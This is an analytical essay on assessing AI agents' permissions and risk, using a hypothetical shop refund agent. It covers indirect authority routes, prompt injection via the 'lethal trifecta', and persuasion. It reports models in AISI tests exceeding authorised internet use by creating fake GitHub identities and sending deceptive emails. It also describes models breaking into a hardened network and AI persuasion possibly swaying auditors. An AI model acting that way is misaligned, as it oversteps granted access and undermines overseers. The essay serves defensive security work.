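AISI also found 19 unsanctioned actions during tests with live internet access. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos and two to Sol. These counts can't be turned into rates without knowing how many runs each model had. The researchers tied all 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so they are closer to a few incidents than to 19 separate ones.

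The models in these tests affected real people by creating fake GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails. OpenAI explains that AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools and work more like human attackers. AISI authorised them to attack only the simulated networks, but didn't explicitly tell them how they could and couldn't use the internet. As with Crane's token, the access was much broader than the narrow purpose it was granted for.

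For the refund agent, the useful probability is therefore how often this model, with these instructions, refunds the wrong person when it deals with this shop's customers. A test on hacking challenges is very weak evidence of this. The shop could get a better estimate by having someone check a random sample of past refunds. If three refunds in a sample of 1,000 were wrong, the best estimate would be 0.3%, or €300 a day at full volume. The shop would need to check a new sample after changing the model or the prompt, even though the agent's tool and permission inventory would look the same.

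### Can a more capable model raise the ceiling?

The €100,000 ceiling is the same for every model only if no model can get around the limits. A test from late 2026 shows how much the ability to get around limits can depend on the model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with security specialists. The models started with a computer on the network but no login for the company's Windows domains. They had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

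GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run of the attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. All three began with the same access, which included no domain credentials. An assessor who concluded from this that the models couldn't administer the research systems would have been right about Sol but wrong about the other two. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

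Real companies should usually be harder to break into unnoticed than the test network, which had automated protection but no security team responding to alerts. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. Some Windows protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

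Still, the results weaken the idea that the inventory determines how severe a harm could be and the model determines how probable it is, because a capable model can increase both. When the insurer's inspector requests a €201 refund and the payment provider rejects it, she learns that the limit stops an ordinary request, but not whether it would stop an agent that looked for a way to get a key with a higher limit.

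I would expect this to matter little for most refund agents today, because nothing in their work pushes them toward attacking a payment provider.

 It matters much more for agents that test security or administer networks, since looking for ways around restrictions is part of their job.

### What agents do with their access

Simulations of this kind put models in unusual situations, so Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents gives a better idea of ordinary use. About 8,000 of those calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible. Most of them were probably harmless, since even a polite, correct email to a customer is irreversible.

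Anthropic also had Claude score each call from 1 to 10 for risk, where 1 means no consequences if something goes wrong. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while agents that traded cryptocurrency on their own averaged 2.2. In Stein's categories, retrieving a record is perception and making a trade is action, so an inventory that treated action tools as more dangerous would rank the trading agents as riskier. The trading score may be low because some trades were simulated, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether they were, but reading private data can still do serious harm.

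Operators might watch powerful agents more closely, which would weaken the link between access and harm. Anthropic's data gives this idea mixed support. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. But some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic notes that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. This pattern, along with the rise in automatic approval among experienced users, suggests that agents often get the least human review on the tasks where they do the most.

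Human involvement can fall without mistakes rising. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People may have stepped in less because they had less to correct. Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic notes that it may not ask at the right moments.

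The 0.8% figure is a share of calls, not jobs, because Anthropic sampled individual calls. A coding agent that edits a file 200 times therefore counts 200 times as much as an agent that makes one payment. If every job took 50 calls and no job had more than one irreversible call, the same 0.8% would mean that 40% of jobs included an irreversible call. The real share of jobs is unknown because Anthropic couldn't link its customers' separate requests into sessions.

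The study is also limited to a single developer's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data. Several of the riskiest groups of calls looked like security tests instead of real work. Most importantly for the insurer, the study measured what agents did and how risky it looked, but not whether anyone suffered a loss.

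### Permissions that agents never use

Anthropic observed the calls that agents made, but not everything else they had permission to do. Stein's data covers published tools and their downloads, but not calls. Software development and other IT work account for 67% of those tools but 90% of the downloads.

An agent may use only a small part of the access it has been granted. Suppose the refund agent issues 40 refunds averaging €30 on a typical day, for a total of €1,200, or 1.2% of what it is allowed to pay out. If 1 refund in 100 is wrong, the expected loss is €12 a day.

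The shop could lower its limits to 100 refunds of €100 a day and leave larger refunds to staff. The ceiling would fall by 90%, to €10,000, while the expected loss from everyday mistakes would stay at about €12. The best argument for removing unused permissions is that it greatly reduces the worst possible loss while barely affecting the agent's normal work. Crane, for example, didn't need a token that could delete volumes.

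In a cloud system, an administrator can look for unused permissions by comparing an agent's policy with the log of its requests. But the agent may later use a permission it has never used, as the arithmetic for clean test runs shows.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls a day and has permission to delete a database worth €500,000. After 300 days, its log contains 300,000 calls and no deletions. The 95% upper bound on the chance of a deletion is about 3 in 300,000 per call, or 1% a day, so the expected loss could be as high as €5,000 a day. The true figure is probably far lower, but ten months without a deletion isn't enough to rule out that this unused permission carries the largest expected loss in the inventory. The calculation also assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it has, which could stop being true if it is attacked or its model is replaced.

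Logs can also make a necessary permission look unneeded. An agent that restores backups may use its most powerful permission only once a year. If an administrator removed every permission that had gone unused for 90 days, the agent would lack this one in an emergency. Having a person switch on such a permission for a few hours when it is needed is usually better than removing it or leaving it on all year.

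### How to test whether ratings predict incidents

Stein provides ratings but no data on incidents, and Anthropic's data on calls doesn't include their outcomes. To find out whether inventory ratings predict harm, researchers would have to rate agents before anything went wrong and then record what happened with all of them.

Public incident reports are a poor basis for testing whether permissions predict harm. They cover the agents whose owners complained, and they can be wrong about severity. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, describes "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. A study that relied on such entries would record a temporary loss as permanent.

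An insurer could better test whether permissions predict harm by using data from its own customers. It would rate each agent's inventory when the policy began and record the model, the job, the number of calls and how often a person reviewed them. After a year, it would compare the ratings with the claims. Claims have a value in euros, and customers have a reason to report losses to an insurer that they would not make public.

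The study would have to be large, because serious incidents are presumably rare. If 1% of low-rated agents and 2% of high-rated agents led to a claim each year, the insurer would need about 2,300 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 in each group, it would expect one claim from the low-rated agents and two from the high-rated ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

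A study of whether permissions predict harm would have to account for supervision. Suppose payment agents request a wrong transfer 1 time in 100, and staff catch 95% of these mistakes. Then 1 request in 2,000 leads to a wrong transfer. Unsupervised email agents with the same error rate send 1 wrong email in 100. A simple count of incidents would make the payment agents look 20 times safer, and a reader might wrongly conclude that access to money reduces risk.

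If access mainly determines how severe the harm is, the ratings should predict the size of claims better than their number. But high-rated agents might have claims no larger than those of low-rated agents with the same workload, perhaps because the owners of high-rated agents keep better backups. The insurer would then have little reason to charge more for a long list of permissions.

A simulation could separate the effects of the model and its access more quickly. Souly and colleagues compared models and tried different instructions. A new study could also vary access by running each scenario on several models with full internet access, with permission only to download files, and with no connection. This would show how much each restriction reduces harm, and whether a restriction that stops an older model also stops a newer one. The models might recognise the simulation, so the insurer's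 claims would still be needed to check whether the results hold for real agents.

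## How do permitted actions combine into indirect routes?

The refund agent's inventory lists no permission to ship goods, and its tool for writing order notes scored only 1 out of 4. But if the shop's warehouse runs a program that reads order notes and ships a replacement when a note reports a damaged item, the agent can cause shipments by writing notes. An assessor who looks only at the agent's own tools will miss this route.

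### Permission and authority

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003), a paper on access control, describes this difference as one between permission and authority. A permission is a direct right to perform an operation on a resource. Authority covers every effect a program can cause, whether through its own permissions or through other programs it may interact with.

In Miller and Shapiro's example, Alice and Bob are programs, and only Alice has permission to read the Unix system file /etc/passwd. If Alice may also send Bob messages, and she sends him copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without ever getting permission. His authority depends on the permissions, since Alice needs access to both the file and Bob. It also depends on Alice's behaviour, since she might not send the text.

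The refund agent is in Bob's position. It has no permission to ship anything, but it has authority to cause shipments if the warehouse program acts on its notes.

The difference between permission and authority matters when a shop tries to limit an agent. The principle of least privilege, a common security rule, is to give each program only the privileges it needs. Miller and Shapiro point out that it's unclear whether "privilege" means permission or authority. If a shop took away its agent's shipping tool and instead let it write notes to the warehouse program, it would reduce the agent's permissions, but perhaps not its authority.

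A list of permissions can also mislead someone investigating an incident. Miller and Shapiro describe a "caretaker", a small program that forwards Bob's requests to a resource until Alice switches it off. This is good practice because Alice can withdraw Bob's access at any time. But a security officer who lists everyone with permission to use the resource will find the caretaker and not Bob. Likewise, if the shop sends €5,000 of goods to the wrong people, its list of who may create shipments will contain the warehouse program and not the refund agent.

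### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the best-known account of how one program can misuse its permissions on behalf of another party. It tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also saved usage statistics in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write to any file there. The billing records were in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing records.

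Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one it was using. The customer had authorized it to write the debugging output, and the company had authorized it to write the statistics.

Hardy considers but rejects having the compiler check file names. A check for the billing file would leave other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and a ban on the whole directory would block people allowed to write there. He prefers a system in which the customer identifies the output file and hands over access to it together. The compiler would then use the customer's access to write the debugging output. A customer who couldn't write to the billing file couldn't hand over access to it.

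The warehouse program may be a confused deputy too, since it uses its shipping permission at the request of whoever wrote the note. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the shop intended. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a requester's authority as what the requester is entitled to cause, not only what it may do directly. For example, a person who pays through a payment gateway has no access to the banking system but is entitled to cause the payment, so the gateway isn't confused. Similarly, if the shop wants its agent to arrange replacements, the warehouse program isn't confused. In either case, the inventory should list shipments among the effects the agent can cause.

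The refund agent is also a deputy for the customers who write to it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a similar case in which a user asks an agent to show all employee salaries. The user has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does. If the agent answers, it uses its own permission when it should have used the user's. Checking the user's identity wouldn't prevent this, because the user is who they claim to be. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there.

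*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways agents make Hardy's problem harder. First, an agent's decisions depend on its prompt and vary from run to run, while a compiler follows fixed code. Second, the authority behind an action may come from a chain of people, companies, agents and services. Third, the harmful request can arrive as text inside a document or an email, whereas Hardy's customer had to name the file.

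### Searching for indirect routes

An assessor can look for indirect routes by drawing a graph of the shop's systems. The graph has an arrow from a program to anything it can change, and an arrow from a resource to any program that reads it. Suppose that each shipment lowers the shop's stock count, and that a purchasing program orders more goods when stock runs low. The graph then looks like this:

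```
Customer text --> Refund agent
                    |--> Refunds
                    |--> Outgoing emails
                    |--> Order notes --> Warehouse program

|--> Shipments

|--> Stock count --> Purchasing program

|--> Supplier orders

Payroll program --> Salary payments
```

The assessor starts at the refund agent and follows every arrow. She then follows every arrow from the places she has just reached, and repeats this until she finds nothing new:

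| Round | Newly reached |
|---|---|
| **1** | Refunds, outgoing emails, order notes |
| **2** | Warehouse program |
| **3** | Shipments, stock count |
| **4** | Purchasing program |
| **5** | Supplier orders |
| **6** | Nothing, so the search ends |

The search is fast even for a large company because it follows each arrow at most once. It has found two effects that aren't in the agent's inventory, shipments and supplier orders. It never reaches salary payments. (Staff also read the notes and customers read the emails, but effects through people need separate treatment.)

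Miller and Shapiro call the result an arrangement-only bound on authority, because it depends only on how the permissions are arranged, not on what the programs do. For each effect, the assessor gets either a "no", meaning that the agent can't cause the effect however the programs behave, or a "maybe", meaning that a route exists but the programs along it might never act as required.

The "no" is the useful answer, because the search in effect treats every program as hostile. Even if the warehouse program did the worst it could with the agent's notes, it couldn't change anybody's salary. But a "no" is unreliable if the graph is missing a connection. If the assessor didn't know that the payroll program reads order notes to calculate bonuses, she would wrongly conclude that the agent couldn't affect salaries. Miller and Shapiro also leave out hidden channels and flaws in the software that enforces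 permissions.

The same method can bound which permissions an agent could gain, which is a separate question from what effects it could cause. If nobody can give the refund agent a shipping credential, it can never get permission to ship, but it might still cause a shipment.

Someone investigating a wrong shipment can follow the arrows backwards from shipments to the warehouse program, the order notes, the refund agent and finally the text that customers write. A customer with no account on any of the shop's systems might therefore be able to cause a shipment.

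Drawing the graph takes much more work than searching it, and researchers have begun to automate that work. *AgentFlow* (2026) builds a dependency graph from an agent's program code. From this graph it produces a kind of inventory, with each agent's prompts, models, tools, memory and connected agents, and it can also check whether outside text might influence a sensitive tool. It reports a risk if three conditions hold:

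- The text can reach the agent's context, meaning the material the model works from.
- The agent can call the sensitive tool.
- The influenced context can affect the inputs that the agent gives the tool.

For the refund tool, customer emails meet all three conditions if the agent chooses the amount. If the payment software instead took the amount from the order database, an email could still affect whether the agent issued a refund, but not how large it was.

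*X-AgentRed* (2026) draws a graph of tools across all the services a user has connected. For each pair of tools, a language model judges whether the effect of one could satisfy a precondition of the other. An arrow means that one tool could help another run, though the second tool may have other preconditions. This works well for finding routes to test, but is less suitable for ruling routes out because the model might miss a connection.

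### Checking the warehouse program

A "maybe" about shipments doesn't help the shop much, because it covers everything from one replacement mug to the whole warehouse. The assessor can narrow that range by finding out what the warehouse program does. Miller and Shapiro call the result a partially behavioural bound, because it accounts for some programs' behaviour and assumes the worst about the others.

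She might find any of the following in the program's code:

| What the program does with a note | What the refund agent can cause |
|---|---|
| **Uses it only to choose a delivery time** | No replacements, and no supplier orders through this route |
| **Ships one replacement per order, worth up to €80, to the address on the order** | Replacements for existing orders only |
| **Ships any item to any address given in the note** | Shipment of everything in stock |

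In the middle case, if 6,000 recent orders qualify for a replacement, the agent could still cause shipments worth up to €480,000, compared with €100,000 a day in refunds. The tool that scored 1 out of 4 would then have a higher maximum loss than the one that scored 3. The shop could cap the loss at €1,600 a day by having the warehouse program send at most 20 replacements a day.

In 1976, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied whether a right could spread to people who shouldn't have it, and they similarly advised removing "reliable" users and programs before running the test. An owner can give anyone access to their own file, so a test that includes the owner always finds that access could spread. At the shop, the head of IT can change any permission, so the assessor should leave her out, because including her would make the answer "maybe" for everything.

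For some small programs, researchers can prove the tighter bound mathematically. In *Reasoning about Object Capabilities with Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity*, Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens consider a web page with an outside company's advertisement. The page gives the advertisement a wrapper, a piece of code that lets the advertisement change its own box and returns an error if it tries to reach the rest of the page. The wrapper itself has access to the whole page, so a search of the graph would indicate that the advertisement might change anything on the page. By including the wrapper's behaviour in their analysis, they can prove that the advertisement can't change anything outside its box.

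A behavioural bound is easier to invalidate than an arrangement-only one. If a programmer changes how the warehouse program handles notes, the assessor's result may no longer hold, even if no permissions have changed, so she should record which version she checked. A "no" from the graph alone would still hold, provided the new version had no extra access.

The bound would be much harder to narrow if the warehouse program were itself a language-model agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that such agents are particularly likely to become confused deputies, because developers generally don't train models to question whether the person or program instructing them has the authority to do so. The assessor could read the warehouse agent's instructions but couldn't be sure it would follow them for every possible note. A limit of 20 replacements a day in the courier's system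 would be more reliable.

### What happens with a browser or code execution?

Suppose the shop gives the refund agent a browser so it can look up parcels on the courier's website. The graph now needs an arrow from the agent to every website that accepts input. If the browser is logged in as an employee, the graph also needs arrows to everything that employee can do online, which may include payroll, so the answer for salary payments changes from "no" to "maybe".

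Even a browser with no saved logins makes the "no" answers less reliable. Miller and Shapiro's analysis relies on the rule that a program can gain access only through access that already exists. Websites with passwords break this rule, because a password is just text that anyone who finds it can use. An agent that comes across a payroll password in an old email can log in, although nobody gave it access to payroll.

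Code execution has a similar effect, since a program the agent writes can use any file, credential or network connection available on the machine. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) shows this with an inventory of the tools in one coding-agent session. The agent had a shell, which runs typed commands, and named tools for particular effects. Takashita removed the named tools for each effect from the analysis and found that the agent could still reach 5 of 10 effects through the shell. Only 30% of the tools were visible at the start of the session, but they included the shell, so the agent could already reach every effect.

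Takashita examined only one session, so the proportions may differ for other agents. But the problem is general. ChatGPT, for example, has several routes to the same Google Drive files. Eight of the ten applications that Cihon and colleagues scored could execute arbitrary code, so an assessor would get "maybe" as the answer to almost every question about most of them.

The shop can get its "no" answers back by removing arrows. It could run the agent in an environment that can connect only to the courier's website and the services the agent already uses, or replace the browser with a tool that takes a parcel number and returns the parcel's status.

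Miller and Shapiro illustrate the same choice with two Unix commands that copy a file. With "cp", the user types two file names and the program opens the files itself. It could be asked to copy any file, so it needs access to all the user's files. With "cat", the user's shell can open the two files and hand them to the program, which needs no other access. Most agents today resemble "cp", because they get a broad login and use it on whatever the task requires.

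### Can an algorithm always find the answer?

The search of the shop's graph always ends because the graph has a fixed number of arrows. The problem becomes much harder if programs can change permissions while they run, for example by sharing files, creating accounts or starting other agents.

In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) used an access matrix to study how permitted actions combine. The matrix has a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands can change the matrix if certain rights are already present. For example, a command might let Sam give Joe the right to read a file if Sam owns it. Commands can also remove rights, or create and destroy users, programs and resources.

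Harrison and colleagues asked whether any sequence of commands could add a particular right to a cell that lacked it. If no sequence can, the starting matrix is "safe" for that right. They proved that this question is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every set of commands and every starting matrix.

Their proof uses a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. They showed how to write a set of commands that imitates any such machine:

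1. Each cell of the tape is a program in the access matrix, and each program owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
2. The symbol in a cell is a right that the program has over itself. The machine's current state is another right, held by the program at the machine's current position.
3. Each move of the machine is a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters new ones. If the machine runs past the end of the tape, the command creates a new program.
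4. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state.

No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state. An algorithm that always decided safety could do this, so it can't exist.

Harrison and colleagues proved that some sets of commands make the question undecidable. An assessor may still be able to settle it for a particular shop, or for every system that follows certain rules. Harrison and colleagues stressed this, writing that people who verify operating systems would have to consider restricted or individual cases. Miller and Shapiro write that the result is "often misunderstood to say this calculation is never decidable".

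They identified two kinds of system for which an algorithm always works. In a mono-operational system, each command makes only one basic change. The shortest sequence of commands that leaks a right has a limited length, because nearly every step has to add a new right and the matrix has limited room for them. An algorithm can therefore try all sequences up to that limit. Tripunitara and Li later found an error in the proof of how hard this problem is and supplied a corrected proof. Mono-operational systems are too simple to be realistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes.

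The question is also decidable if no command can create anything, because the matrix then has a finite number of possible states. For example, with 5 programs, 20 resources and 3 kinds of right, the matrix has 300 entries that are either present or absent, which makes 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10⁹⁰. Harrison and colleagues showed that this version of the problem is complete for polynomial space, so the time needed probably grows exponentially in the worst case.

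*Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, describes a more practical example from the same year, a system presented by Jones, Lipton and Snyder in which an algorithm can decide security in time proportional to the system's size. But *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, notes that the question remains undecidable even for monotonic systems, in which commands can add things but never remove them.

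An assessor can avoid undecidability by accepting more "maybe" answers. She can ignore every command that removes a right and treat all the accounts that programs might create as one account with all their rights combined. Commands in this model check only whether a right is present, so these simplifications can't hide a leak. The search must end because the simplified matrix has a fixed size and rights are only added to it. If the search finds no leak, the real system has none, but if it finds one, the answer is "maybe".

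The assessor doesn't need any of this for the refund agent, because that agent can't change permissions. She would need it for an agent that can share company documents or start other agents with its own credentials.

### Effects that need two permissions at once

Suppose the shop changes its warehouse program to ship a replacement only if a note requests one and the courier records list the parcel as lost. The refund agent can write notes but can't change the records. A separate tracking agent can change the records but can't write notes, so the two agents can cause a replacement together but not alone.

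Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that such cases defeat any method that checks each agent separately and then assumes that the combination is safe. He represents them with rules that have several preconditions:

{note requests replacement, parcel listed as lost} → replacement shipped

{replacement shipped} → stock count falls

To find everything a group of agents can do together, the assessor starts with the set of capabilities they have directly. She looks for a rule whose preconditions are all in the set, adds its effects, and repeats until no rule adds anything new. Neither rule applies to the refund agent's permissions alone, but with both agents' permissions she gets a shipped replacement and then a lower stock count. Spera calls the final set the closure. The time needed to compute it grows at most in proportion to n + m × k, for n capabilities and m rules with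 up to k preconditions each.

A graph with ordinary arrows can't represent the first rule exactly. If the assessor draws an arrow from each precondition to shipments, she gets "maybe" for both agents, which is cautious but too broad. If she leaves the arrows out because neither precondition is enough on its own, she gets "no" for both agents and misses what they can do together. In Spera's method, the "no" for the refund agent holds only as long as the tracking agent doesn't list parcels as lost when they aren't.

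Spera found such joint preconditions in 42.6% of 900 records of tasks that used several tools, taken from two public benchmarks. The tasks were ordinary, so this shows that tools often depend on each other in this way, but not how often the result is dangerous. Spera works for a company and has filed a provisional patent on his method. He acknowledges that security researchers have studied for decades how combined capabilities give extra privileges, and presents his contribution as a precise version of that idea for AI agents.

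### Rules about combinations

An assessor without time to draw a graph can check the inventory for known dangerous combinations. The best-known rule comes from the software developer Simon Willison, whose *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker may be able to use prompt injection to make such an agent send out private data, because language models can't reliably tell their operator's instructions from those in the content they read.

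The refund agent has all three. It reads customers' orders, anyone can email it, and it can email anyone. None of these entries looks alarming on its own, and reading email scored only 1 out of 4 and sending it only 2.

Willison argues that MCP makes the combination easy to create by accident because it encourages users to mix tools from different developers. Each developer may have secured their own tool, but none controls what else the user installs. A single server can also contain the whole combination, as in Willison's example of GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can write, read private code and publish changes. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), a large survey of MCP servers, found that 27.2% had at least one tool that an attacker could exploit for part of such a combination. Nearly every category of server offered all three parts.

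Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties unless a human approves its actions or some other reliable check is in place:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes changes such as refunds and order notes, so the rule covers harmful actions as well as leaks.

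The refund agent violates the rule. The shop could remove A by letting the agent read emails only from trusted senders, but a customer-service agent has to read emails from strangers. It could remove B, but the agent can't handle refunds without seeing orders. Or it could restrict C by having staff approve emails, notes and refunds. This is feasible at 40 refunds a day, though Meta warns that people may approve requests blindly.

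The shop would still need approvals for email even if the agent could write only to addresses that appear on an order, because an attacker could place an order. A better design would start a new session for each customer and give the agent access only to that customer's orders. The agent could then leak little that the customer didn't already know.

Meta applies its rule to each session, so an assessor has to watch for information that passes between sessions. Suppose the refund agent copies part of a customer's email into an order note, and another agent with access to private data later reads the note. If the shop treats all order notes as trusted, the second agent appears to lack property A, even though it is reading text from a stranger. In one of its examples, Meta deals with this by filtering an agent's data according to who originally wrote it.

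Some researchers have written such rules in a form that software can enforce. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a fictional company's policy prevents any agent from having permission both to read the database and to send external email. If an agent would get both, the software removes the email permission. The rule is simple to check against an inventory, but it would stop the refund agent from answering customers.

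*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) restricts where data can go instead of which tools an agent can have. Each piece of data carries a list of permitted destinations, and anything made from several pieces can go only to destinations on all of their lists. Suppose that Anna's order may go to Anna or the order database, and that Ben's may go to Ben or the order database. The agent can email Anna about her own order, but it can send a summary of both orders only to the order database.

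This allows more useful work than a ban on combinations, but it works only if the lists are correct and the software tracks every movement of data. Jiang and colleagues limit their claims to these conditions. Their method wouldn't stop the warehouse program from acting on a note if the program read it in a way the software didn't track.

Combination rules also cover only the dangers anticipated when they were written. Willison's rule is about leaks, so it doesn't apply to a refund agent that causes €480,000 of unnecessary shipments. Meta's rule covers those shipments if the agent reads untrusted text, but Meta states that following the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes.

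### Checking a whole toolset

Several studies from 2026 argue that assessors should examine all of an agent's installed components together. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) observes that a sequence of authorised calls can have a combined effect that no policy was meant to allow. *Agents as Software* (2026) proposes analysing an agent's prompts, tools, memory rules and workflow together before the agent runs. The analysis would check whether each action is valid, whether data flows only where it should, and which workflow steps the agent can reach.

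*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) applies this idea to skills, which are packages that users install to teach an agent new tasks. Its software, SkillReact, checks combinations of installed skills, including when a user adds a new one. Its method comes from research on Android phones, where an earlier tool analysed 13 million pairs among 11,996 apps for risky communication.

Checking only pairs keeps the work manageable, because an agent with 40 skills has 780 pairs but 9,880 groups of three. But a dangerous group of three may contain no dangerous pair, as in Willison's rule. *When Safe Skills Collide* acknowledges two other weaknesses that it shares with the Android research. The software can be wrong about what a skill can do, and it can find only the kinds of danger on its list.

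What an agent does with a combination of skills also depends on its model, whereas Android apps follow fixed code. When the researchers tested a risky combination on three of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku issued the whole chain of actions, Claude Sonnet refused, and Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only the download. A search of the graph would show only that the chain might happen, whichever of the three models was used.

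## Which effects does the list leave out?

A search of the shop's graph follows the refund agent's notes and emails only as far as the people who read them. Their next actions depend on what they believe, which no list of permissions records. If the shop also added a website chatbot that had no tools and only answered visitors' questions, an assessor would give it the lowest possible rating, but it could still change what thousands of people buy.

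### Effects through people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a system can influence people through conversation alone. It reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with an AI model or a human who argued for the position, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinions compared with that group:

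| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **132 members of the public** | None | 4.7 |
| **19 professional canvassers** | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| **87 top performers from a persuasion tournament** | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| **56 elite debaters** | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| **43 of the same debaters, after coaching** | About 8 more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 |
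| **AI models** | A prompt telling them to persuade with information | About 12.9 |

Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they deliver. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the models did no better than the coached debaters. An assessor could therefore usefully record a chatbot's limits on message length and speed. Software would have to enforce the length limit, because the models only loosely followed the one the researchers set in the prompt.

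In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. If Claude had the same effect in a million conversations, it would raise an extra £213,000 without a payment tool.

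That extrapolation is generous, because people may part more easily with a bonus they have just received than with their savings, and the participants had volunteered for paid conversations with strangers. Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about 4.5 months after the conversation. But an action can outlast the opinion behind it. If a chatbot persuades the owner of a small firm to pay a fraudster, changing her mind later won't recover the money.

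These effects are indirect by definition, because a human decides whether to donate and then makes the donation. An assessor who gives Claude the lowest directness rating in this experiment is right, and the empty list of action tools is accurate. The problem is measuring directness, which is a poor guide to harm through persuasion.

It seems better to keep the narrow definition of direct impact and assess persuasion separately. If changing someone's mind counted as direct impact, every chatbot would have it, and the term would no longer distinguish a system that drafts a letter from one that sends it. Someone could object that a changed belief is itself a change in the world, and that a chatbot's words reach the reader directly. Chan and colleagues partly support this objection. They note that even a simple predictive algorithm may shift its users' interests instead of getting better at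 predicting them, and they count this as an increase in agency.

Persuasion could also weaken the approval rules that an inventory does record. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system might influence the people who audit it. Their participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. An employee who checks refunds all day may be more sceptical than someone chatting about policy. Still, a shop that requires approval should show the employee the order and delivery records, not only the agent's case for the refund.

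### Many agents, small actions

An inventory usually describes one agent, but an action that is harmless once may do damage when many agents take it. Permission to read a public web page is about the mildest entry an inventory can contain. Yet if 200,000 agents each check a government website once a minute, the site receives about 3,300 requests a second. A site built for 1,000 a second would stop working for everyone. Stein raises this possibility for government websites and emergency phone lines, which governments designed for human use.

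Agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose 10,000 shops use copies of the refund agent, and each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of wrongly paying out its full €100,000. The average loss across all the shops is €100,000 a day, whether or not the failures are related. The worst days are very different:

| How the copies fail | Most days | A very bad day |
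|---|---|---|
| **Independently** | Two shops or fewer lose money | Seven or more shops fail about once in 33 years, for a loss of at least €700,000 |
| **All together** | No shop loses money | All 10,000 shops fail about once in 27 years, for a loss of €1 billion |

Real agents would fall somewhere between these extremes. If *n* agents each fail with probability *p*, and any two of them have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the number of failures is:

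√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ))

With 10,000 agents, a correlation of 0.01 between their failures makes the standard deviation of the number of failures about ten times as large as it would be if they failed independently. Each shop's inventory is the same whether or not failures are correlated, so an insurer who covers all the shops also needs to know which model each one uses.

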